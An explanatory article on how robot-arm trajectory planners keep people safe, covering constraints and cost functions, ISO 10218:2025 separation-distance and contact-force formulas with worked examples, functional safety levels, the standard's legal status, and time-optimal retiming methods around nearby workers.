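# How trajectory planners keep robots safe around people, and why complex tasks are hard to specify

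## What a trajectory planner does and how it can keep people safe

A trajectory planner is software that works out how a robot moves from where it is to where it has to be. Most of the planners discussed here drive robot arms. When an arm works next to a person, one way engineers can build in safety is to have the planner return only motions that keep to certain limits, such as a minimum distance from the person or a maximum speed close to them.

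A robot arm might move objects from one end of a workbench to the other while a person works there. A laptop lies open on the bench, and one of the objects is a cup of water. The arm has seven joints, like the KUKA model that Beck and Kugi (2022) use in *Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, so seven angles, called the joint positions, describe its posture completely. To carry the cup across, the arm passes through a sequence of postures. That sequence, without any timing, is the path. A trajectory is a path together with the time at which the arm reaches each posture.

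In its slides for the textbook *Modern Robotics*, Northwestern University writes a path as θ(s), where θ is the joint positions and s runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A second function, the time scaling s(t), gives the point on the path that the robot has reached at time t. Combining the two gives the trajectory θ(t). The distinction between path and trajectory matters for safety because a robot can follow the same path at different speeds. The arm can move the cup 1.2 metres in two seconds, at an average of 0.6 metres per second, or in six seconds, at an average of 0.2. It sweeps through the same space either way, but at the higher speed it needs more room to stop and would hit harder.

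A planner can therefore protect the person by changing the path, the timing, or both. According to *Trajectory planning*, a page of LaValle's textbook on planning, planners usually compute a collision-free path first and then a velocity for each point along it. Once that path is fixed, the planner can protect the person only by slowing the robot down.

### Constraints and costs

Besides a start and a goal, a planner needs constraints, which are conditions that every permitted motion must satisfy. Some come from the arm itself, whose joints have a limited range and whose motors have limited torque. Others come from the bench, where the arm must not pass through the laptop, and from the person.

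Many motions usually satisfy all the constraints, so the planner ranks them with a cost function, which assigns a number to each motion. The planner then searches for the motion with the lowest number. The cost function often includes travel time and jerkiness. Beck and Kugi point out that speed and smoothness conflict: fast motions are preferred in factories, but smooth ones resemble human reaching, and people feel less safe near a fast robot.

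In *SERoCS*, a design for robots that share factory work with people, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) have the planner minimise the expected cost of the robot's trajectory, given predictions of how the person and the surroundings will move. The robot's hardware must be able to carry out the trajectory, and the trajectory must keep the combined state of the robot, the person and the surroundings safe at every moment, with probability one.

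The human-motion model in the same design adds Gaussian noise to its predictions, and a Gaussian gives some probability to deviations of any size. Strictly, then, no finite distance from the person would guarantee safety with probability one. A working system has to assume some bound on how a person can move, and its guarantee holds only if the person stays within that bound.

The safety condition is a hard constraint, so the planner may not break it, whatever it would gain by doing so. Costs are different because the planner trades them against each other. Suppose that half a metre of the cup's path runs close to the person, and the engineers want the arm to go no faster than 0.25 metres per second there. If the limit is a hard constraint, that stretch takes at least two seconds. Now suppose the engineers put the limit in the cost function instead, so that the cost is the time in seconds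 plus a penalty of 2 for every metre per second above the limit.

- At 0.25 metres per second the stretch takes 2 seconds and incurs no penalty, so it costs 2.
- At 0.5 metres per second it takes 1 second and incurs a penalty of 0.5, so it costs 1.5.

The planner returns the second motion, at twice the intended speed. It is working correctly, since this motion minimises the cost function that the engineers wrote. If they raise the penalty from 2 to 8, the optimal speed becomes exactly 0.25, but only when half a metre of the path runs close to the person. If the person shifts along the bench so that a full metre runs close to them, going faster saves twice as much time, and the optimal speed rises to about 0.35 with the same penalty. A soft limit that holds in one layout can therefore fail in another, even when the software hasn't changed.

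A planner can blur the line between constraints and penalties. Beck and Kugi describe one, TrajOpt, that converts constraints it cannot yet satisfy into penalties while it searches. This lets it start from a bad motion and improve it step by step. The finished motion may still violate a constraint, so a system that relies on that constraint has to check the motion and reject it if it fails.

Many planners test for collisions only at separate moments, and as Beck and Kugi note, a collision can occur between two of them. An arm moving at one metre per second, with a test every tenth of a second, travels ten centimetres between tests, which is more than the width of a wrist. Testing more often takes more computing time. TrajOpt instead tests an approximation of the volume that the arm sweeps between one moment and the next.

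Hard constraints can also slow the work, because sometimes no motion satisfies them all, for instance when the person leans right across the bench, and then the arm has to wait. Liu and colleagues complain that the collaborative robots on the market in 2018 gave up efficiency for safety in this way. Most of them shut down when they predicted a collision, and softened the impact if a collision happened anyway.

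### The layers of a robot system

The planner is one of several layers, each of which uses different information about people. Beck and Kugi distinguish a decision layer (which divides the work between person and robot), a motion planning layer and a controller. Industrial installations add safety functions that can stop the robot regardless of the other layers.

The decision layer, or task planner, has the most information. In Liu and colleagues' example, a worker fits two parts together while the system tracks the worker's movements and infers the current step of the job. Once the parts are together, the robot fetches the tool the worker needs next and hands it over. The task planner may also have a label for each object, so it can issue an instruction such as "move the cup to the right-hand end". But it passes down only a target position or some parameters of the cost function.

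A trajectory planner represents a person as a moving shape. Planners commonly approximate objects with simple convex bodies, which are quick to test for collisions, and they need a prediction of where each moving body will be. The cup is also a shape, attached to the gripper. The planner doesn't account for the cup being open and full of water unless someone encodes this as a constraint or a term in the objective function, for example by limiting how far the gripper may tilt.

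The motion controller has even less information. In *Trajectory Generation*, Lynch and Park (2024) describe its input as a steady stream of goal positions and velocities that it has to make the joints follow. That stream usually contains nothing about people. Some arms measure the torque in each joint, and their controllers can use an unexpected reading to detect a collision and make the arm yield. By then the arm has already touched something, and the reading alone does not show whether it was a person or a shelf.

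A safety function is a part of the control system that reduces risk and must meet a set level of reliability. One example is a laser scanner wired to stop the arm when anything enters the area around the bench. The scanner detects only that something is there and perhaps how near it is, but it is useful because it is reliable and independent. According to OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter from the US workplace safety regulator, the safety-related parts of a control system must meet stricter design and testing requirements than the rest. The devices that confine a robot to a restricted space must also work independently of its control program.

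OSHA advises that when an installation relies on low speed for safety, a safety function should monitor that speed. An ordinary planner that slows the arm near a person is therefore not enough on its own, since a software fault or a bad prediction could make it return a fast motion, and a separate safeguard has to catch the error. The planner keeps the arm inside the monitored limits so that the safety function seldom has to interrupt the work.

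Some researchers want the software to do more. Liu and colleagues pair a long-term planner, which searches for efficient motions, with a fast short-term controller responsible for safety. In such a design, the safety guarantee depends on how the motion is computed rather than on the scanner, so the assumptions behind that computation need the same scrutiny as the hardware.

### From fenced cells to shared workspaces

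For most of their history, industrial robots worked behind fences. According to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), the first one in an American car plant began pulling parts out of a die-casting machine in 1961, and the country's first robot-related death happened at a car plant in 1979. The victim was Robert Williams, a Ford employee in Michigan. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987) gives the fullest account. Williams had gone up to the third level of an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The court dates this to January 26, but the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* puts it a day earlier. The machine kept working, and by Layne's account half an hour passed before anyone found him.

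The Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) records that a jury awarded the family $10 million against the manufacturer, Litton, which then settled for less. Litton blamed Ford for letting Williams in while the lock-out system was off. According to the Computer History Museum, the family argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Both accounts describe a machine that moved whether or not anyone was in its way.

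The usual remedy was to keep people and robots further apart. In 1984 another Michigan worker got past a safety rail, and a robot pinned him against a steel pole and stalled, still pressing on his chest. His employer later replaced the rail with a chain-link fence, according to *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a report from the CDC, the US public health agency. The CDC believed this was the first documented robot death in the United States, although Williams had died five years earlier. Fences do least for people who have to work inside them. Of the 41 robot-related deaths that Layne found between 1992 and 2017, at least 24 happened during maintenance, and 32 involved direct contact with a robot moving under its own power. Most of the cases seem to have involved traditional industrial robots, so they are little guide to the safety of arms built to work beside people.

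A fence also rules out any job in which a person and a robot handle the same part. Around 2013, Volkswagen and BMW brought robots into final assembly alongside workers. Liu and colleagues report that at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a worker holds a sheet of insulating material against a car door while the robot spreads it out and glues it down. Before the robots came, the task strained workers' elbows so much that they had to rotate off it after an hour or two. For this kind of work, manufacturers built lighter arms, which do less damage when they hit someone.

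Engineers now rely largely on two methods instead of the fence. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away, or slow enough, to stop before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting permits contact but limits how hard it can be. OSHA notes that installations often combine the two, so that the robot runs fast when nobody is near and slows to a speed at which contact would be acceptable when somebody is. The main international standard for industrial robot safety is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) traces the standard's origins to accidents like the two in Michigan.

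### Forbidden motions and intended ones

Even if the arm at the bench keeps to every limit on distance, speed and contact force, its planner could return a motion that carries the cup straight over the open laptop because that is the shortest path, or one that tips the cup because that avoids turning the wrist. It could also keep the cup level and take it around the far side of the bench, which is presumably what the person wants. Leaving the arm parked would not complete the task, but it would also break no limits as long as the person stayed clear of the arm.

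The constraints only determine which motions are permitted, and all of these are. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, the cost function expresses the intended behaviour, meaning which of the permitted motions people want. If the cost function measures only travel time, the planner moves the cup over the laptop.

An engineer who anticipates the laptop can forbid the space above it whenever the gripper holds a cup, which rules out the motion over the keyboard. But someone has to anticipate each combination of objects, and next week the arm may be carrying a pot of paint past a stack of signed contracts. A rule about how close a moving arm may come to a person needs only modest changes from one job to the next, whereas how a person wants the things on the bench handled depends on the things and often on the person.

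## ISO 10218:2025: the distance and contact limits a robot must respect

ISO 10218 limits how close a robot arm may come to a person at a given speed and how hard it may touch them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition in February 2025. It has two parts, one for companies that make robots and one for those that install them.

### What the two parts cover

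Part 1 applies to the robot alone. Its scope statement, in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine, since an arm with no gripper or program cannot do any particular job. Part 2 applies to the finished installation and is written for integrators, who fit the arm with a gripper, program it and set it up where people work.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 one. It reports that Part 2 used to cover the robot system, meaning the arm, its gripper and the equipment around it. Part 2 now covers the "robotic application", which also includes the workpieces and the task program. At the bench from the previous section, these are the cup and the instructions for moving it.

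The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the application. An arm sold for work beside people may be safe with a padded gripper, but the same arm holding a knife is a different application, and the integrator has to assess it again.

Both parts cover industrial workplaces only. Part 1 excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it would not cover the same arm clearing a kitchen table at home. It also excludes the mobility hazards of an arm mounted on a moving platform. Balancing robots need separate standards.

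The 2011 edition of the standard listed four ways for people and robots to share a workspace but gave no technical detail on how to implement them. ISO supplied this detail in 2016 in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which contained formulas for separation distance and tables of contact limits. For nine years integrators had to combine the two documents. The 2025 edition moves most of the specification into Part 2, largely into its annexes. Anyone claiming to follow the standard must comply with the annexes marked normative, while those marked informative offer guidance.

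| Annex of Part 2 | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| C | Required reliability of each safety function | Normative |
| L | Formulas for the separation distance | Normative |
| M | Force and pressure limits for 29 body regions | Informative |
| N | Methods for measuring contact forces and pressures | Informative |

Annex M matters more than its status suggests. The main text of Part 2 refers to it, and Hartmann and colleagues call it an essential reference for setting up the safety functions. An integrator who chose looser limits would presumably have to justify them.

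### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest distance at which a robot under speed and separation monitoring can still stop in time. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) defines it for every person in the workspace and every hazardous moving part of the robot system. If the arm's elbow is nearer to a person than the gripper is, the separation is measured from the elbow.

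*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from the technical specification as a sum of six terms:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and brakes.
- S_r is how far the robot travels during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
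- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a hand or other body part can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the system doesn't measure how fast the person is moving, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, a walking speed. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) traces this figure to ISO 13855, a general standard on where to place safeguards. Someone who stumbles or lunges towards the arm can move faster, and then the formula no longer ensures that the arm stops in time.

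Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, write the sum in a form that a planner can use. They assume that the robot moves towards the person at speed v, takes a time T to react and then brakes at a constant rate a. The person walks towards it at speed v_h throughout. A single margin, C, now stands for the intrusion distance and the measurement errors together:

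S_p = v_h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C

The robot needs T seconds to react and v/a seconds to brake, so the person walks for T + v/a seconds. The robot covers vT before the brakes engage. While braking, its average speed is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a).

### From a distance to a speed limit

A planner usually needs the formula the other way round. It has a measurement of the current distance d to the person, and it needs to know how fast the arm may go. The maximum speed is the one at which S_p equals d. Setting the two equal, multiplying by 2a and gathering the terms that contain v gives:

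v² + 2(aT + v_h)v = 2a(d − C) − 2aT·v_h

Adding (aT + v_h)² to both sides turns the left side into the square of v + aT + v_h. On the right, the term 2aT·v_h cancels. Taking the square root then gives the speed limit:

v = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

Suppose the person at the bench may approach at 1.6 metres per second, the arm brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the reaction time is 0.15 seconds and the margin is 0.25 metres. The table shows the arm's maximum speed at three distances and how each distance is used up.

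| Distance to person | Maximum speed towards person | Person's travel | Robot's travel while reacting | Braking distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s | 0.89 m | 0.15 m | 0.21 m | 0.25 m |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.08 m | 0.06 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.49 m | 0 | 0.24 m | 0 | 0 | 0.25 m |

(Rounding accounts for the missing centimetre in the middle row.)

The arm must be still when the person is 0.49 metres away, because the person could move 0.24 metres closer during the reaction time and the margin takes up the other 0.25 metres.

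The person's assumed walking accounts for more than half of the distance in the first two rows. If the system could rely on the person standing still, the speed limit at one metre would rise from 0.56 to 1.60 metres per second. But a person measured as standing still can start walking at any moment.

Better equipment also raises the speed limit. Cutting the reaction time to 0.05 seconds would allow 0.79 metres per second at one metre. Braking twice as hard with the original reaction time would allow 0.91 metres per second, but braking that hard, at half the acceleration of gravity, would probably spill the water.

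*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* calculates a separation distance of about 0.8 metres for the UR3, a small arm with a reach of 0.5 metres, when it moves at 0.5 metres per second. A person sharing a bench with this arm would often be closer than that, and the arm would then have to slow down or wait.

A survey of sensing methods, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), gives a much shorter distance, 0.236 metres, for a larger arm, the UR10e, moving at 5 metres per second. The calculation leaves out the intrusion distance and the error in the person's position. It also assumes that the arm stops in 100 milliseconds and within 50 millimetres, but an arm braking evenly from 5 metres per second would travel 250 millimetres in that time. Correcting this raises the distance to about 0.44 metres. The survey's reaction time of 4 milliseconds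 covers two cycles of the robot's control loop. If a camera took another 100 milliseconds to report the person, the distance would grow by 0.66 metres, because the person and the arm would be approaching each other at a combined 6.6 metres per second.

The braking figures therefore need evidence. Part 1 now describes safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance. For robots without these functions, manufacturers must measure how the arm stops at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of its maximum speed, load and extension.

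Many factories use a fixed boundary instead of continuously adjusting the robot's speed. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), industrial installations usually surround the robot's workspace with a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when someone crosses it. The integrator has to place the curtain far enough away that the robot can stop from its working speed before the person reaches it. This is simple and reliable, but it doesn't suit tasks where a person works at the same bench as the robot, because that person would be inside the curtain all day.

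### Limits on contact

Speed and separation monitoring would keep the arm in the example still while a person is within 0.49 metres. Power and force limiting allows it to keep moving, provided any contact stays below limits on force and pressure.

The standard distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, which researchers also call unconstrained contact, the arm bumps into a body part that can move away. In quasi-static contact, also called constrained contact, the body part is trapped, for instance when the arm presses a hand against the bench. A trapped hand cannot escape the force, and the motors may keep pushing after the first impact, as they did in the 1984 accident in Michigan.

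The limits in Annex M are unchanged from the 2016 specification, which gave pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body, with separate values for the two kinds of contact. Pain normally begins well before injury, so limits based on pain should leave a safety margin, but later injury and pain studies suggest that some of them are too lax. Part 2 now requires the integrator to do a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head.

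Each region has limits for both force and pressure because the same force can affect the skin very differently depending on the contact area. A force of 100 newtons spread over ten square centimetres of padding exerts a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. Through half a square centimetre of metal edge, it exerts 200 newtons per square centimetre. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and the force limits for broad or padded surfaces. Integrators can therefore reduce the danger without slowing the arm, by rounding edges, enlarging contact surfaces or covering them with soft material.

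A planner cannot control a contact force directly, because the force arises only once the arm has hit someone. It can control how much energy the arm carries into the collision. To relate the two, engineers model the body part as a spring of stiffness K. Compressing a spring by a distance x takes a force F = Kx and stores an energy E = ½Kx². Eliminating x gives:

F = √(2KE), or equivalently E = F²/(2K)

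*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the next step, in which engineers turn the energy limit into a speed limit using the effective masses of the robot and the body part. An effective mass is the mass that acts at the point of contact. If m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, the energy available to compress the spring is ½μv², where v is their relative speed and μ = m_r·m_h/(m_r + m_h). The speed limit is then:

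v = F_max/√(μK)

For example, using illustrative figures rather than values from Annex M, a force limit of 200 newtons and a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre give an energy limit of 1 joule. If the arm's effective mass is 6 kilograms and the body part's is 3, the reduced mass μ is 2 kilograms and the arm may move at up to 1 metre per second. Halving the force limit cuts the permitted energy to a quarter and the permitted speed to a half.

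If the body part is pressed against the bench and can't move away, it behaves as if it had unlimited mass. μ then rises to the arm's full 6 kilograms, and the permitted speed drops to 0.58 metres per second with the same force limit. The calculation covers only the initial impact, so the controller must also limit how hard the motors push afterwards.

The spring model is a simplification, and a new clause in Part 2 requires integrators to measure, as well as calculate, the forces and pressures that occur when the robot makes contact. Annex N describes the instruments, which use springs and damping material to imitate a body part, and explains how to measure the worst cases. The integrator has to pick the points to test, which takes experience, as Hartmann and colleagues note. The instruction handbook must give the user the contact areas, effective masses and limits.

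Hartmann and colleagues expect these measurements to raise the cost of even simple installations, and suggest some companies may give up on collaborative robots where they don't strictly need them. They hope simulations will eventually find the critical points and reduce the number of physical tests. They think keeping the robot at a distance from people will often remain the better choice for work at higher speeds.

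### Why a planner that obeys the formulas is not enough

Besides setting speed and contact limits, the standard limits how often the protection itself may fail, which is the concern of a field called functional safety. An installation could therefore fail to meet the standard even if an engineer programmed the speed and contact limits into the planner as hard constraints and every motion it returned satisfied them.

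The usual measure of a safety function's reliability is the performance level (PL), defined in ISO 13849-1. It runs from PL a to PL e and depends largely on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour of operation. That probability must be below one in 100,000 at PL b and below one in a million at PL d. A function just inside the limit for PL d would fail dangerously about once in 114 years of continuous running. A hundred such arms running continuously would average nearly one such failure a year, though a failure would injure someone only if they were in the arm's way.

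The 2011 edition generally required PL d for all robots, but the new edition varies the level by safety function and type of robot. According to IBF Solutions, the default is PL d for a protective stop, which halts the robot when a sensor detects someone, and for the function that holds the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. The default for the emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand, is PL c. Part 1 also creates a class of weak robots whose arms weigh no more than 10 kilograms, exert no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. These generally need only PL b.

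IBF Solutions calls the annex that lists the levels in Part 2 informative, while Hartmann and colleagues class it as normative. The difference may be small in practice since, according to IBF Solutions, a designer can depart from a default level after a more thorough risk assessment.

European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as any function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. This definition applies regardless of the technology, and the regulation explicitly allows safety components to consist of software. If a planner's output were the only thing keeping the arm away from the person, the planner would be performing a safety function, and someone would have to show that it met the required level.

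This is very hard to show for an ordinary planner. It usually runs on a general-purpose computer alongside other programs, any of which may delay or crash it, and it relies on sensors that can also fail. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* points out that a proximity sensor on a collaborative robot must itself meet the required performance level. According to *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*, a device often cannot serve as a safety component because of how it works, although technical progress can change that within several years.

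A correct calculation can therefore produce a dangerous motion. Suppose the camera freezes for one second while the person walks from 2.6 metres away to one metre away. The planner still uses the old distance, for which the formula permits 1.83 metres per second. The limit at the person's real distance is 0.56 metres per second, so the arm is moving at more than three times the permitted speed even though it passes the planner's check.

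Planners also make assumptions that would be unacceptable in a safety function. When Faroni and colleagues estimate how long a path will take, they set the person's walking speed to zero, because nobody can predict it reliably in advance. This assumption is reasonable for choosing between paths, as long as something else enforces the real limit while the arm moves.

A separate safety function does that job. Its settings also need protection, because an incorrect braking rate or reaction time would invalidate the calculation. The new edition requires checksums that reveal whether the settings have changed. It also requires manufacturers and integrators to assess the threat of cyberattack, because an intruder who altered or disabled a safety function could injure someone.

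### The legal position in late 2026

Neither part of ISO 10218 is law. The European edition of Part 1 describes the standard as a voluntary means of meeting the requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive. But manufacturers have a strong reason to follow a standard once the European Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal, because authorities then presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A manufacturer who doesn't follow the standard has to show in some other way that the machine meets those requirements.

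*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the list on 7 September 2026. It also repeals the entire list from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive, so the standard's status under the Directive will last 135 days.

The Commission has been preparing a first list under the new Regulation. IBF Solutions reports that it should appear before the end of 2026 and include the vast majority of the standards on the current list. According to the draft minutes of an April meeting, the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), officials were reviewing about 670 standards and planned to restrict a listing where a standard doesn't cover the Regulation's new requirements. They gave AI safety as an example. A company that used machine learning to detect people might then have to prove the safety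 of that component separately, even if the rest of its installation followed ISO 10218.

At the April meeting, France also objected to the draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, which ISO 10218 relies on for its method of risk assessment. The draft would allow alternatives where physical guards are impractical, and France considered this incompatible with a requirement in the Regulation for physical barriers. Participants agreed that the draft needed to be aligned with the Regulation. The effect on robots that rely on sensors instead of a fence is unclear.

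The Regulation's duties fall on manufacturers, a term broad enough to include a factory that builds its own robot installation and puts it into use. The exemption for machinery designed specifically for research and used temporarily in a laboratory probably covers many of the experimental arms used to test new planners.

The US equivalent is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which adopts both parts of ISO 10218:2025 in full, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025). A3, the automation industry's trade association, released the two US parts in September 2025. It has since added a third part on the use of robot cells, as Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* reports. R15.06 is also a consensus standard and does not have the force of law on its own.

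### What the limits do not cover

All of these rules are meant to protect people. ANSI says the American edition is meant to improve the safety of personnel who use industrial robots. The formulas contain distances, speeds, masses and forces, and the object in the gripper affects them only through properties such as its weight and edges.

Part 1 excludes loads that are dangerous by nature, such as molten metal and acid, from its scope. The Machinery Regulation extends its protection to property "where appropriate", so a lawyer might argue that the laptop on the bench is covered, but the separation formulas and contact limits do not protect it.

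When the person is 1.5 metres away, the arm may carry the cup towards them at up to 1.02 metres per second, whether the cup passes over the laptop or around it. ISO 10218 gives no way to state which path the person prefers, or to check whether the planner's motion is the one they wanted.

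## Slowing down or changing the path when a person comes near

The speed limit in ISO 10218 drops when a person comes near, but the standard does not specify whether the planner should slow the arm on its current path or move it along a different one.

The simplest response is to slow the arm by a fixed rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors two fields around the robot. The arm runs at normal speed while the outer field is clear, slows steadily as a person comes nearer, and stops when they enter the inner field.

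Speed-scaling rules multiply the planned speed by a factor between 0 and 1, without checking whether the motors can brake quickly enough. Palleschi, Hamad and colleagues, in *Fast and Safe Trajectory Planning*, compared speed scaling with a planner that recomputes the timing of the whole remaining path. They ran eight trajectories five times with each method. The planner completed all 40 runs, while speed scaling completed 33 because it sometimes commanded decelerations the arm could not produce.

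### Retiming a fixed path

Recomputing the timing without touching the path is called retiming, and finding the fastest permitted timing is time-optimal path parameterisation. It takes three steps.

The planner first reduces the motion to one variable. The arm's seven joint angles all depend on the progress s along a fixed path θ(s), so the planner only has to choose how fast s grows. If ṡ is the path speed and s̈ the path acceleration, the joint velocities are θ′(s)ṡ and the joint accelerations are θ′(s)s̈ + θ″(s)ṡ².

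Next, it turns every limit into a bound on the path speed and acceleration. If a joint is limited to 2 radians per second, and at some point on the path it turns 4 radians per unit of s, then ṡ can be at most 0.5 there. Torque limits can be converted in the same way, because the torque on a fixed path depends linearly on s̈ and ṡ², apart from a constant for gravity. *cuRoboV2-Fast* (2026), a recent planner that respects torque limits, uses this to evaluate the robot's dynamics once and reuse the result as the timing changes. The person adds another bound. If the separation formula allows the arm to approach them at speed v, and the arm gets g metres closer per unit of s, then ṡ can be at most v/g. This bound disappears where the arm is moving away from the person.

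Finally, the planner divides the path into short steps and finds the fastest speed profile. It works with the squared path speed, x = ṡ², because a constant path acceleration u over a step of length Δ changes x by exactly 2Δu. An acceleration limit therefore restricts how much x can change per step.

Suppose the cup's path is 1.2 metres long and s is the distance along it in metres. The motors allow a speed of up to 1 metre per second, and acceleration or braking of up to 1 metre per second squared. The person is leaning in, which lowers the speed limit to 0.4 metres per second between s = 0.6 and s = 0.8. With points every 0.2 metres, x can change by at most 0.4 per step.

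| Position | Upper limit on x | After backward pass | After forward pass | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 m | 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.63 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.75 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The backward pass starts at the end of the path, where the arm must be at rest. It finds the highest x at each point from which the arm can still brake in time for everything ahead. The forward pass then starts from rest and accelerates as hard as those values allow. The motion takes 2.8 seconds, but would take 2.2 seconds if nobody were near.

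### Stopping before the person arrives

The table treats the person as a fixed speed limit on part of the path, which doesn't account for the person moving. In *Time-Optimal Path Tracking with ISO Safety Guarantees*, Fujii and Pham (2023) replace the speed limit with a requirement that the robot be stationary whenever a collision happens. They point out that no robot can prevent every collision, since a person can always walk into a stationary robot.

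Fujii and Pham's method needs a fixed path, the measured distance to everything that moves, and a maximum speed for people. It does not predict where anyone will go. Hands can accelerate at up to 6 metres per second squared, so they consider such predictions unreliable with affordable sensors.

Before the arm moves, the planner runs a backward pass from every point on the path instead of only from the end. Each pass finds the speeds at every earlier point that would still let the arm stop where the pass began. Fujii and Pham call these speeds the stoppable set. The planner also stores how long each stop would take.

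During the motion, the planner repeats three operations in every control cycle:

1. For each point on the remaining path, it calculates how soon a person could touch the arm if the arm were there. This is their distance from the arm, less any protective distance, divided by their maximum speed.
2. It picks the farthest stopping point for which the arm would reach every point on the way before a person could.
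3. It runs the forward pass towards that stopping point and sends the first speed command to the arm.

For example, a person moving at 1.6 metres per second could cover the 0.8 metres to the arm's planned stopping point in 0.5 seconds. The arm may continue if it needs 0.4 seconds to reach that point and stop, but if it needs 0.6 seconds, the planner has to choose a stopping point closer to the arm's current position.

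Fujii and Pham prove that this timing is optimal, meaning that if the arm moved any faster along the path, some movement of the person would lead to a collision while the arm was still moving. The proof relies on the fact that if the arm can stop at a near point from a given speed, it can also stop at a farther one. The farthest safe stopping point therefore allows the widest range of speeds, and if the arm were commanded to move faster, it could not stop there.

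The theorem compares only motions along the same path, so a different path might still be quicker. It also assumes that the measured distances and the maximum human speed are correct. In the experiments the protective distance was zero, which left no allowance for measurement errors.

All the experiments were simulations. In one, two cars raced to a goal 25 metres away while a wall came towards them at 20 metres per second. The cars' top speed was also 20 metres per second, and they could brake at 100 metres per second squared. One car used the new method and the other an earlier controller by Zanchettin and colleagues, which sets the speed from the current distances and velocities and a fixed stopping time. Braking from top speed takes only 0.2 seconds, but Fujii and Pham tuned the stopping time by hand to 0.55 seconds because a shorter one could leave the controller without a solution.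 The car with the earlier controller stopped well before the wall arrived. The car with the new method braked as hard as it could, stopped almost exactly when the wall reached it, and got to the goal first.

In a further test, a simulated six-joint industrial arm moved back and forth while an obstacle zigzagged in front of it at 1.6 metres per second. The test was then repeated with six obstacles. The arm stopped before colliding and stayed within its joint limits. Preparing a path took an average of 0.40 seconds with a graphics processor and 4.03 seconds without one, and each control cycle took at most 6 milliseconds.

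These obstacles could not react, so the tests do not show how a person would respond to an arm that brakes at the last moment. Fujii and Pham report that when a person moves ahead of the robot along its path, the robot repeatedly accelerates and brakes behind them. Fujii and Pham would prefer smoother motion, even if it took longer. An arm carrying a full cup would also need much tighter acceleration limits, which the method can accommodate.

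### When the person stands on the path

Suppose the person rests an elbow on the bench, right on the cup's path. They could touch the robot arm there instantly, so no stopping point at or beyond the elbow is safe. In terms of the table, the speed limit at the elbow falls to zero, and the time needed to pass grows without bound. Retiming can't get the arm past the elbow, so the arm stops short of it and waits.

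Palleschi and colleagues accept this outcome and let the person resolve the conflict by moving away. They argue that production requirements don't always allow a robot to change its path, and that a fixed path is easier for people to predict. In one of their tests, an arm cut the wrapping off a package. When a person stood nearby, its approach took 4.54 seconds instead of 2.22, but the cutting took 6 seconds either way. Waiting is reasonable if the person is only reaching over for a screwdriver, but someone soldering a circuit board could block the arm for half an hour.

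Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021), in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine slowing down with replanning. One layer of their system plans a collision-free trajectory at full speed. A second layer scales that speed by the largest factor that the separation rule and the joint limits permit. When this factor falls to 0.2 or below, the scaling layer requests a new trajectory that starts from the arm's current posture.

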